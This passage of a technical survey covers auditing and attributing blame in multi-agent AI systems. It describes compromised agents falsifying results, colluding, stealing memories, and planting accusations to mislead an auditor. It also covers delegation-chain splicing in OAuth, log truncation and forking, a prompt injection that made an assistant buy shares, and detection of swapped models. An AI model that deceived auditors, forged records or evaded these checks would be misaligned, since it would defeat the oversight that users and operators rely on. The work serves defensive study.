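A signed receipt is a less demanding option. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a gateway that signs a receipt for each message it admits, since a message can appear in a log without the receiver having accepted it. With a receipt, the reading agent could prove that the mailing agent had accepted m2 and was wrong to call it malformed later. But if the mailing agent refused to issue a receipt, the auditor would again have two suspects.

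### How often the auditor found the attacker

Laws and colleagues tested the auditor on the recorded gpt-6.1-sol runs of their thirteen attacks. The auditor used the same model.

They measured recall, the share of cases in which the blame set includes the attacker, and precision, which also accounts for the set's size. For precision, a set of two that includes the attacker scores 50%, and a set without the attacker scores zero.

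| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | 99% | 99% |
| Intermediate falsification | 83% | 83% |
| Always choosing the least capable agent | 92% | 92% |
| Sending the task back and forth | 100% | 100% |
| Extracting memories, prompts or model names (four attacks) | 100% each | 100% each |
| Rewriting the user's task | 100% | 50% |
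| Altering the list of completed work | 100% | 50% |
| Padding the task with useless text | 100% | 50% |
| Appointing itself coordinator | 100% | 50% |
| **Average of all thirteen** | **98%** | **83%** |

The four attacks with 50% precision alter text that someone else signed, either the user's task or earlier agents' results. This breaks a link, so the protocol always blames two agents. These scores follow from the design and are little evidence of the auditor's judgement. For the nine attacks that the language model judged, recall and precision both averaged about 97%, while a random guess among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

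The recorded attacks came from a system without signatures, which probably makes the four altered-text attacks look easier to catch than they would be in practice. An attacker that knew about the protocol wouldn't need to change Ana's signed request. It could put the padding, or the claim to be coordinator, in the "remaining" field of its own message and sign it. The message would pass all the cryptographic checks, so detection would depend on the language model. The experiments don't cover this version. None of the thirteen attacks tested the case in which a signed violation, such as an altered deadline in an agent's own message, identifies one agent. That case depends on the security of the signatures, which is a much safer assumption than a language model's judgement.

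Intermediate falsification was the hardest attack to attribute, probably because the auditor couldn't check facts that only one agent had. The auditor would have the same trouble with a false sales total, because the trace contains the reading agent's summary but not the file. This is a serious weakness, since false content is the main problem that permissions can't prevent and an audit is supposed to catch.

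The wording of the auditor's prompt also made a large difference. Laws and colleagues compared three prompts on seven of the attacks:

| Prompt | Average recall | Intermediate falsification | Choosing the least capable agent | Extracting one agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs | 64% | 49% | 30% | 14% |
| Their own, which describes the attacker's possible goals | 96% | 83% | 92% | 100% |
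| Their own, with a short description of each attack | 97% | 88% | 92% | 100% |

With the Who&When prompt, the auditor looks for the agent whose mistake led to the wrong answer. An agent that asks another for its memories may not have made a mistake, which presumably explains why this prompt did worse than guessing on that attack. Once the prompt mentioned theft of confidential information as a possible goal, the auditor found the culprit every time. Describing the individual attacks added only one point to the average, so the auditor needs to be told what kinds of harm to look for but doesn't seem to need a list of known attacks.

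### What the auditor takes for granted

The prompt that scored 96% states that exactly one agent is an adversary and requires the auditor to name one even if none looks malicious. Laws and colleagues reason that a user would call the auditor only after noticing something wrong, such as a bad answer or an unusually high bill. But they didn't test the auditor on runs that had failed without an adversary, so the 96% measures only how well it picks a culprit when there is one.

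Results from a different system suggest that telling an auditor that something went wrong can mislead it. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with its own agent, and planted a defect at one of the first five steps. Every agent filed a report, and a language model acting as auditor used the reports to decide where the defect had entered. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor found the right step in 26.0% of cases if it had been told there was a defect, and in 38.2% if a neutral prompt allowed that nothing might be wrong. The wording made no difference when the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

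Arslan also ran the auditor on chains with no defect, in which no agent had reported a problem. With the neutral prompt, it made no accusation in any of 7,996 cases. When told in the prompt that there was a defect, the auditor agreed in 62.3% of cases with one model and 83.3% with the other. Arslan doesn't treat this as evidence that auditors invent defects, because the auditor was only accepting what it had been told. Laws and colleagues' auditor receives the same kind of instruction.

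The other assumptions are that users are honest, the auditor is trustworthy, every public key belongs to the right agent, and malicious agents don't collude. If the reading and mailing agents were working together, an auditor told to find exactly one adversary could name only one of them. The tests also used short chains, with about three handoffs in a normal run. A trace with a hundred steps would give an attacker more places to hide and the language model much more to read.

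### Reports, conclusions and raw documents

Arslan's main experiment concerned what the auditor reads. In its report, each agent described what it had observed and could also name the step where it thought the defect had entered. The auditor mostly repeated these suggestions. In the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, it was right in 70.5% of cases when an agent had named the true step, but in only 4.1% when none had. A random guess among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time. When the same auditor read the original documents from the cases where no agent had named the true step, it was right in 60.3% of them.

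Arslan then deleted the clause that named the suspected step from each report and left the observations unchanged. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in the cases where the agents had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had been right. More capable auditors showed the same weakness. In a sample of cases where the agents had been wrong, the deletion raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

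These agents made honest mistakes, but an attacker could probably exploit the same habit. The "result" field in a Verified Execution Trace is free text, so a compromised reading agent could add that the orchestrator seemed to have sent it the wrong file. The signature would prove only that the reading agent made the accusation, but the auditor might believe it. An auditor for Ana's task should therefore have access to the sales file and perhaps read the agents' observations before their opinions about one another.

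### What happened outside the messages

The Verified Execution Trace records what agents tell each other, but none of its ten fields records a tool call. If the reading agent held a token for Ana's whole account, it could email the customer list to an outsider, then pass an accurate summary to the mailing agent. Every check would succeed, and the language model would not flag the content.

Ordinary activity logs don't solve this problem if the agent or its operator writes them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, puts it this way: "The actor is not a reliable narrator of its own actions." Figuera's alternative is for the service that receives a call to write the record. With this protocol, called Sello, Ana's mail server would do the following when an agent sent a message:

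1. Check the agent's token, which includes a public key belonging to Ana.
2. Write a receipt with the type of action, its outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. Encrypt the receipt with Ana's public key and sign it with the server's own private key.
4. Publish it in a public log that outsiders can check for alterations.

Ana could later search the log for every receipt linked to that token. The reading agent couldn't forge or edit them, because it never has the mail server's signing key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

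Receipts depend on services choosing to issue them, and Figuera reports that none currently do. If an agent leaks data through a service that doesn't issue receipts, Ana will find no receipt, just as if nothing had happened. A log operator could also return ten receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten returned would all pass verification. Still, receipts would fill an important gap in the trace, and Ana's company could start by issuing them from its own file and mail servers.

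### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a system's records support attribution. For each action that matters to an audit, they take the true chain of responsibility, from the agent that acted back to the person who started the task. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the records preserve the whole chain:

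```
completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions
```

*Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties recovered per action. The count starts with the agent that acted and stops at the first gap.

Ana's task has two relevant actions, reading the file and sending the email. The chain for reading the file consists of the reading agent, the orchestrator and Ana. The chain for sending the email has four parties, because the task also passed through the mailing agent. If the records preserve the first chain in full but identify only the mailing agent for the email, completeness is 50% and depth is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. With perfect records, completeness would be 100% and depth 3.5.

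If the mail server recorded only Ana's name, the email would add nothing to the depth, which seems right because the log wouldn't show which agent used her account. But depth is hard to interpret without knowing how long the chains are, since an average of two is perfect when people give tasks to single agents but poor when the chains have six.

Nian and colleagues don't report either measure for any system. The nearest evidence comes from Aegis, a tool built by some of the same researchers. It checks calls before they run and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a delay short enough for signed logging to be practical. Its records identified the calling agent and the session, but only part of the delegation chain behind them.

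Nian and colleagues also report a method for cases in which the logs are missing. Each agent's text contains a hidden statistical pattern, and an auditor with the right keys can use it to work out which agent wrote which part. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text's tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods, but this is still too low to accuse anyone. They haven't tested the method against attackers who try to defeat it, and an attacker who built an agent could presumably leave the pattern out.

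They also prove that if a log omits information that a rule depends on, no later audit can determine whether anyone broke the rule, however many events the log contains. The Verified Execution Trace has this problem with permissions. Ana's signed list specifies which agents may take part, but no field specifies which tools or files they may use. An auditor could prove that the reading agent asked the mailing agent to email Ben, but couldn't tell from the trace whether the mailing agent had permission to send mail. Including a hash of the agent's token in each message would probably be enough to connect the trace to the token, provided somebody had kept the token.

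## Whether the record of who delegated to whom can be falsified

Enforcement points compare a token with its parent, Muruaga's gateway evaluates each call using the session's history, and auditors work from a signed trace. All of them rely on a record of the delegation chain. If an attacker can falsify that record, an enforcement point may allow a call it should block, and an auditor may blame the wrong agent.

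Logs often omit part of the delegation chain, so nobody needs to falsify them to hide who acted or for whom. If the mailing agent sends a message with Ana's token, the mail server records Ana's name, just as it would if she had sent the message herself. An investigator may then blame her. If the agent uses its own account, the server records the agent, but nothing in the entry connects the message to Ana or the orchestrator. The investigator then knows which program acted but not for whom, which is a problem if the agent works for hundreds of people.

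Audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or the user's intent, according to *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026). OAuth's token exchange can put the names of both the user and the agent acting for them in one token, and a service that logs both fields records the delegation. But that record is accurate only if the user actually delegated to that agent.

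### Two valid tokens and a false chain

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the IETF's OAuth working group a report titled *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It describes how a compromised agent can get an honest authorization server to sign a delegation chain that never happened.

In a token exchange, the server checks that the user's token (the subject token) and the acting agent's token (the actor token) are each valid. The standard doesn't require it to check that both come from the same task. Suppose Ana's company also has a payroll agent, which works only for Carl in finance, and an attacker has compromised Ana's orchestrator:

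1. The orchestrator keeps the token it received for Ana's task.
2. It obtains a credential that identifies the payroll agent, either by copying one from a log or because the attacker controls the payroll agent too.
3. It sends the server Ana's token as the subject token and the payroll agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both valid, then issues and signs a new token.

```
{
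  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "files.read mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

Every name in this token is genuine, but nobody gave the payroll agent a part in Ana's task. If it's a bearer token, the orchestrator can use it to mail out the customer list, and the log will wrongly show that the payroll agent was involved. Splicing can also widen access where a service trusts some agents more than others. In one of Chhaya's scenarios, a hospital's report generator should handle only radiology images, but a spliced token links it to a cancer specialist and may give it access to that doctor's patient records.

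(If the attacker controls both agents, the orchestrator really did pass Ana's authority to the payroll agent, and the only false impression is that somebody approved this. With a copied credential, the payroll agent took no part at all.)

A signature on a combination of parts doesn't show that anyone checked whether they belong together. This problem is worse when a chain crosses several authorization servers, because each server copies the history from the token it receives. If one server signs a false handoff, it will appear in every later token.

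Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from AI models, and reports no test against a real server. The report therefore shows that the standard permits splicing, but not how many products are vulnerable. A server with its own rules about who may act for Ana could refuse the exchange, and sender binding would make a copied credential useless.

### Does it matter if the history is only informational?

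The standard tells services to treat earlier actors as "informational only" when deciding on access, but Chhaya argues that companies rely on the delegation history anyway. Auditors use it to assign blame, and policy software uses it to check whether a person was involved or how many handoffs there were.

A more basic flaw in the objection is that the rule covers earlier actors, while the false entry in the spliced token is the current actor, the payroll agent. The earlier actor, the orchestrator, really did belong to Ana's task. The standard explicitly lets services consider the current actor, so a service that follows the rule exactly would still act on the false pairing of Ana and the payroll agent.

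Two other replies that Chhaya anticipated are also fairly weak. One is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy server, but splicing works even on a server that fully complies with the standard. The other is that leaving steps unsigned lets a company remove some of them for privacy. Chhaya suggests replacing each removed step with a signed note recording the removal, because otherwise nobody can tell a redacted chain from a spliced one.

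### Remedies and objections

Chhaya proposed three changes to the standard. The server could check that the subject token names the agent in the actor token as a permitted next actor, using OAuth's existing optional field "may_act". Neighbouring steps in the chain could contain matching identifiers, so that a gap would show. Or the server could sign a separate receipt for each handoff. Companies that don't want to wait for these changes can keep their own central list of handoffs and compare incoming chains with it.

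Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a related draft about agents that act for users, agreed with the diagnosis but pointed out that an orchestrator often learns which agents it needs only after the work has begun, so Ana's first token can't list them all. Dissanayaka was considering a request to the server at every new handoff. The server would check the next agent against its policy, or ask Ana, and then issue a token addressed only to that agent. If the token is addressed to the mailing agent, the payroll agent's credential doesn't match it and the exchange fails.

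Chhaya thought the matching rule was sound but warned that it's useless without the policy check. A compromised orchestrator could ask for a token addressed to the payroll agent, and if the server granted every such request, it would be doing the splicing itself. A simple comparison of identifiers would also reject legitimate copies of an agent when a busy service runs dozens of them under different ones. And no agent could delegate while the server was down, which is Niyikiza's objection to central issuing.

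In March, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services questioned whether the standard should require any of this, arguing that whether to allow a handoff is a risk decision for each server, because agents choose their route as they go and no single rule fits every case. Lombardo agreed that a chain of actors needs a standard, but wanted it in a separate draft, and noted that such a chain also discloses past interactions. Lombardo also rejected Chhaya's precedent, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service that came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to.

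Chhaya largely conceded the point about Microsoft, accepted that the matter belongs in a separate draft, and asked only that the attacks be named. To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains, because nobody has told developers to look. This seems right even if Lombardo is also right about the need for local judgement, because a server that never checks whether the payroll agent belongs in Ana's task hasn't made a risk decision.

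### A signed record for each handoff

In June 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, proposed adding a list of signed records to the token, with one record per handoff and the newest first. Their draft doesn't mention splicing, but it does address much of the problem. The record of the handoff to Ana's mailing agent might look like this, with descriptions in place of signatures and identifiers:

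```
{
  "delegator_id": "orchestrator",
  "delegatee_id": "mailing agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": "10:05",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "operation_summary": "Email the sales summary to Ben",
  "root_evidence_ref": "reference to Ana's consent",
  "delegator_signature": "signed by the orchestrator",
  "as_signature": "signed by the authorization server"
}
```

Each signature covers all the fields except the two signatures. The server's signature is required. It proves that the server approved this handoff and that nobody has changed the details since. The orchestrator's signature is recommended but optional, and proves that someone with the orchestrator's private key approved the handoff. If the record has both signatures, a dishonest server can't invent a handoff that the orchestrator never signed, and the orchestrator's operator can't easily deny one that it did sign. The mailing agent signs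 nothing, so the record doesn't prove that it agreed to take part.

A service that receives the token checks both kinds of signature where they exist. It also checks that the recipient in each record is the delegator in the next one, that the times are in order, and that the caller is the newest recipient.

This design removes the mismatch that Chhaya found, because the orchestrator submits only its own token and the next agent's identifier. The orchestrator could still name the payroll agent, since the server only has to confirm that the agent is genuine and active, not that it has a reason to handle Ana's sales file. But the orchestrator couldn't use the resulting token without also authenticating as the payroll agent, and its signature would show that it chose the recipient. The draft also recommends asking the user before an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time, so Ana might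 notice that her summary has nothing to do with payroll.

Much of this depends on the draft's optional fields. Without them, a record contains only the two identifiers, the time, a summary and the server's signature. A service that sees only the final token then can't tell what scope the orchestrator had, so it has to trust that the server narrowed the permissions.

The reference to Ana's consent matters too, because no other signed field has to identify the user. Without it, a dishonest server could take a genuine record that the orchestrator signed while working for Carl and put it in Ana's chain. The timestamps would limit which records the server could reuse. Liu and colleagues write that a second signature prevents a compromised server from forging delegations alone, but it doesn't prevent the server from reusing genuine records in this way.

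The draft covers only linear chains. If a reading agent and a forecasting agent both delegate to the same mailing agent, the list can't represent both routes. Liu and colleagues leave such cases to future extensions. Long chains can also be a problem because of their size. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the recommended maximum of five handoffs could add 5 KB to a token, and many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers by default.

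The June version seems to be the only one, and it expires on 8 December 2026. It is an individual submission that no working group appears to have adopted, and it competes with many others. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), the OAuth group discussed 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation. Participants had no agreed way to choose among them, and the chair gave priority to documents the group had already adopted.

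### Getting the receiving agent to sign

One of the competing drafts, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the mailing agent's missing signature by having each agent sign a proof as it joins the chain. The proof identifies the agent, the user and the services where the agent agrees to use the token, and contains a hash of the previous agent's proof. To add the payroll agent to Ana's chain, a server would need a proof signed with the payroll agent's key.

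*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement. As McGuinness describes it, agents sign their steps, but the authorization server keeps the signatures and puts only its summary of them in the token. This keeps tokens smaller, but anyone who later wants to check an agent's signature depends on the server having kept it.

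| Who signs | What a valid signature proves | How an attacker could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The server approved the handoff | Mislead the server or take it over |
| Delegating agent | Someone with its key approved the handoff | Omit the signature, reuse an old record or steal the key |
| Receiving agent | Someone with its key agreed to take part | Omit the proof, reuse a recent one or steal the key |

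The easiest way for a dishonest server to get around McGuinness's proofs is to issue a token without them, since an attempt to forge the payroll agent's signature would fail. The scheme therefore protects only services that refuse tokens without proofs. These services must also get the payroll agent's public key from an independent source, because a dishonest server could otherwise supply its own key.

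An agent signs its proof before the token exists, so the server can place that proof in another token for the same user, agent and service until the proof expires. McGuinness suggests short expiry times, or giving the agent the new token's identifier in advance so the agent can sign that identifier too.

### Logs with a missing end, and logs with two versions

All these records have to be stored somewhere, usually in a hash-chained log. Suppose the reading agent's log has four entries, with the hashes h(1) to h(4):

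1. Opened the sales file
2. Returned a summary
3. Opened the customer list
4. Emailed the list to an outside address

Rewriting the second entry would break the chain. But if someone deletes the last two entries, the first two still form a valid log, because nothing in the second entry indicates that a third existed.

The deletion can be detected only if somebody outside the log operator's control holds the latest hash. An auditor who has h(4) will notice that the log stops at h(2). This protects only the entries up to the last hash lodged elsewhere. If the company lodges one every hour, an attacker can remove up to an hour of activity undetected, which could include Ana's whole task, since it takes less than ten minutes. Lodging a hash at the end of each task and before any irreversible action would be safer.

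McGuinness's proofs have a similar weakness at the opposite end of the chain. A server can't shorten a chain of proofs it received, but it can start a new one that leaves out the earliest agents. A service can prevent this by requiring a proof for every agent listed in the token.

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Both start with the same two entries, but one continues with the theft and the other with a harmless action. The operator shows the first to the security team and the second to Ana. Each log passes every check, so someone can detect the fraud only by comparing the two and finding different values of h(3). If the operator signed both, the signatures prove the dishonesty.

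A timestamping service doesn't solve this by itself, because the operator can submit hashes from both logs, and each timestamp will correctly show that its log existed at that time. It helps if everyone looks for the latest hash in a single public place, or if the people who receive hashes routinely compare them. PeerReview's witnesses can make that comparison, as long as at least one of them is honest.

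### Agents that lie together

An agent can also sign two versions of the same message. In a Verified Execution Trace, the reading agent could sign one summary for the mailing agent and a different one for the auditor. An honest mailing agent would give the auditor the copy it received, so the auditor would have two signed messages for the same step. But if the same attacker controlled the mailing agent, it would give the auditor whichever copy suited the attacker.

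Colluding agents can falsify any stretch of the record for which they hold all the signing keys, until an honest party receives it. If the orchestrator is honest, the reading and mailing agents can't change the request it signed, but they can invent the summary, the times and even the handoff between them until Ana has her copy of the trace. A record from an independent party makes this harder. For example, if the mail server's receipt shows that the message left at 10:03, the agents can't plausibly date their handoff to 10:06.

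Agents can also leave a helper out of the record. The reading agent could secretly send the file to a third agent, get a summary back and sign it as its own work. A signature identifies the key that produced it but doesn't show which program decided what to sign. The agents' signatures therefore wouldn't reveal the extra handoff, though an enforcement point that controls all their network traffic might block it.

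The worst case is when the same adversary controls both the server and the agent. McGuinness acknowledges that the server's signed receipts and the agents' proofs, even used together, would not detect a falsified record then.

### A true record of a deceived agent

If the keys are safe and services require every signature, an outsider can't add a handoff to the chain, an agent can't alter another agent's entry, and a server can't sign for an agent that refused. These forgeries would let an attacker frame an innocent agent, so preventing them is valuable. But an attacker who can deceive an agent doesn't need to falsify the record in any of these ways.

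In Unit 42's demonstration, a research agent slipped extra instructions to a financial assistant, which then bought 10 shares. A complete set of signed records would correctly show that the user had authorised the assistant and that the assistant had made the purchase, so an investigator who checked every signature would find nothing wrong.

A compromised agent can even use the signed fields to deceive the user. The "operation_summary" in Liu and colleagues' records is free text written by the delegating agent, and the server shows it to the user when asking for consent. If the orchestrator reads the sales file itself and obeys the hidden lines, it could request access to the customer list with the summary "Check Ben's contact details". Ana would also see the requested scope, but she might approve it anyway. The record would then accurately list the orchestrator's request, Ana's consent and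 the server's agreement, but not the hidden lines that caused the request.

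## Whether a swapped agent can be caught and its authority withdrawn

A signature links an action to a key, and sender binding links a token to a key. Neither shows what is using the key. Suppose the mailing agent receives its token at 10:05 and sends Ana's message at 10:08. Any of four things could change in those three minutes:

- Someone copies the agent's key and token and uses them from another computer.
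- Someone replaces the program with a different one that runs under the same name.
- The program stays the same, but the company that supplies its language model starts answering with a different model.
- The program and model stay the same, but someone alters the agent's standing instructions or saved memory.

A change of model needn't involve an attacker, since a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

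### What each check covers

The usual defence against a replaced program is workload identity, for which SPIFFE is the best-known standard. When a program asks for an identity, software on the same machine compares facts about the running process, such as the packaged image it came from, with a list that the operator registered. If they match, the program gets a short-lived certificate and key, which the system replaces automatically before they expire. A replacement program fails this check if the operator registered a hash of the approved image, but it gets the same identity as the original if the operator registered only an account name and the replacement runs under that account.

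*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE verifies which machine or container is running, but not which model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's answers) the agent uses or how it behaves. Many agents call a model that another company runs, so the weights aren't on the machine that SPIFFE checks.

An operator can also publish a signed description of an agent, with its name, skills and network address. This shows who vouched for the agent, but not what is running now. Some proposals add a hash of the model, but Ramil and colleagues object that the hash is only the issuer's statement. Someone who takes over the issuer can approve a swapped model, and no check at run time would reveal the change.

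Hardware attestation is more direct. Some processors can hash the software they load into a protected area and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. Ana's company could compare the signed hash with that of the approved program, and could check the model's weights the same way if the provider loads those into a protected area too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of such hardware as a way to verify models. Attestation only works if the provider agrees to use it, and the hash doesn't cover documents that the agent reads later.

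| What changed | Workload identity | Signed description | Hardware attestation | Statistical test of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a stolen key elsewhere | No, if the thief also has the identity's key | No | Can prevent copying if the chip holds the key | No, unless the thief's model answers differently |
| A different program has the same name | Yes, if the operator registered the image's hash | No, if it uses the same key | Yes | Only if the answers change |
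| A different model is behind the interface | No | No | Yes, if the hash covers the weights | Often, after hundreds of answers |
| Someone altered the instructions or memory | No | Only if it includes a hash of them that someone checks | Only for text included in the hash | Sometimes |

### An attacker with the victim's identity

The one attack that got past Dantuluri and Sundi's broker used a stolen token together with the victim's workload identity. No change to the broker's token check would fix this, because the broker can judge only the messages it receives, which contain a token, a proof that the sender has the right key, and a request. An attacker who has everything the victim uses to create those messages can create identical ones, so any rule that accepts the victim's messages also accepts the attacker's. The same limit applies to Niyikiza's signed requests and to the proofs that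 McGuinness wants agents to sign when they join a chain.

To tell the two apart, the broker needs evidence that the attacker can't copy. A key that never leaves a chip would force the attacker to work from the victim's machine, but an attacker who has taken over the program on that machine can ask the chip to sign. The request's network address can also help until the attacker can send requests from the right network.

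### Testing which model is answering

A statistical test uses only a model's answers, so the provider doesn't have to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues used two such tests to audit three popular unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, testing eight models from each. One test compared the answers with fingerprints, which are patterns in how known models answer carefully chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 services failed. Two of the resellers sold what they said was GPT-5, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-source model.

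Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six services whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The audit is good evidence that model substitution happens, but unofficial resellers probably do it far more than ordinary providers.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint, yet they answered about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to cut costs.

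Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a newer test in October. It is designed for a provider that substitutes only some of its answers, and it works like this:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and saves the answers.
2. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is.
3. The auditor adjusts for differences that affect all 200 answers, since honest providers use different settings.
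4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising, and flags the provider if there are too many.

The score for each answer is

```
z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ v)
```

where the sums run over the word fragments in the answer. Here s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gave to a fragment, H is the value of s that the model would produce on average at that point, and v is the variance of s. An answer from the genuine model should usually have a score near zero. For step 3, the auditor chooses the temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are) that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. Step 4 counts scores above 3. The limit comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and for short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B it was seven out of 200.

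The table shows how often the test caught a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of its answers. Mei and colleagues created these cases by mixing real answers from each substitute model with answers from their own copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
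| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a model from another developer but can completely miss a previous release. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 raised the 33% detection rate to 62% but left the 0% rate unchanged. False alarms were fairly rare. Among 26 honest services, most had them in well under 1% of audits, and the worst had them in 6.9%. An auditor who tested that service every week would still get three or four false alarms a year.

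The test has serious limits for catching a swapped agent. It needs the weights of the advertised model, so Ana's company couldn't use it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. It also needs hundreds of answers, and the mailing agent would have sent its message before that many were collected. Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates of up to 25%, but an attacker who swaps an agent's model would probably replace all of its answers. Step 3 adjusts for anything that all the answers have in common, so the results may not carry over to a complete swap.

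A dishonest provider can also try to detect test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Altered instructions sometimes affect the statistics too. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It flagged another provider that does this in only 0.4% of audits with short answers and 52.5% with long ones, and that provider's compressed weights could account for some of the alarms. An auditor couldn't tell from either result whether the model or the instructions had changed. An attacker might also add one line, such as an order to copy an outsider on messages about sales, which would leave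 almost every other answer unchanged.

A hash is a better check for standing instructions because the operator can compare it with the approved version's hash before each task. Saved memory is harder to check this way because it is supposed to change.

### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

Once someone detects a swap, they need to withdraw the agent's authority. The simplest method is to wait for its access token to expire, which doesn't require notifying anyone. However, many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can exchange for new access tokens. If an attacker steals that too, a short expiry time on the access token provides little protection.

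The issuer can also revoke a token before it expires. With a central server, this takes effect at the next call, but an offline enforcement point has to wait for its next list of revoked tokens. Revoking a token cancels everything derived from it only if the enforcement point looks up every token in the chain, because the last token may not be on the list even if its parent is.

Suppose an orchestrator delegates to a reading agent, which delegates to a translation agent. The orchestrator's five-minute token expires at 10:05, so the other two agents' tokens must expire by then. At 10:02, an attacker copies the reading agent's token and key. Someone notices at 10:03 and revokes the reading agent's token.

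| How the enforcement point checks for revocation | When the stolen token stops working | Time available to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| It asks a central server at every call | 10:03 | 1 minute |
| It downloads a list at 10:04 | 10:04 | 2 minutes |
| It next downloads a list at 10:10 | 10:05, when the token expires | 3 minutes |
| It doesn't check | 10:05, when the token expires | 3 minutes |

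In general, the attacker has

```
(r − c) + min(e − r, d)
```

where c is the time of the theft, r the time of revocation, e the expiry time, and d the delay before the enforcement point has the new list. If the list arrives after the token expires, revocation makes no difference.

Revoking the reading agent's token also disables the translation agent's token, but the orchestrator can keep working and delegate to a replacement. If the attacker had stolen the orchestrator's key, someone would have to revoke the first token in the chain, which would stop all three agents. Neither revocation undoes what the attacker has already done, and a large theft can take only a few minutes.

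### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for websites. The companies had given Drift tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept the tokens in its own cloud, so anyone who broke into that cloud could also reach the companies' Salesforce data.

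Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. According to the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded material from several code repositories. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, without having to trick the chat agent's model.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

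Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own case. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning what was there. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

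A five-minute token would have lasted long enough for that export, but probably not for the days of preparation. Much would have depended on the refresh tokens the attacker had also stolen.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They didn't notify Cloudflare until 23 August. The support cases contained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens, which its customers had pasted into messages. Revoking Drift's access didn't disable those tokens, so Cloudflare had to find and replace them itself. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

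Drift's tokens for other services took longer to withdraw. On 9 August, the attacker used some of them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and then revoked the tokens. Salesloft later replaced the keys that Drift used for all its OAuth connections, which made the remaining affected tokens useless. Customers who connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time.

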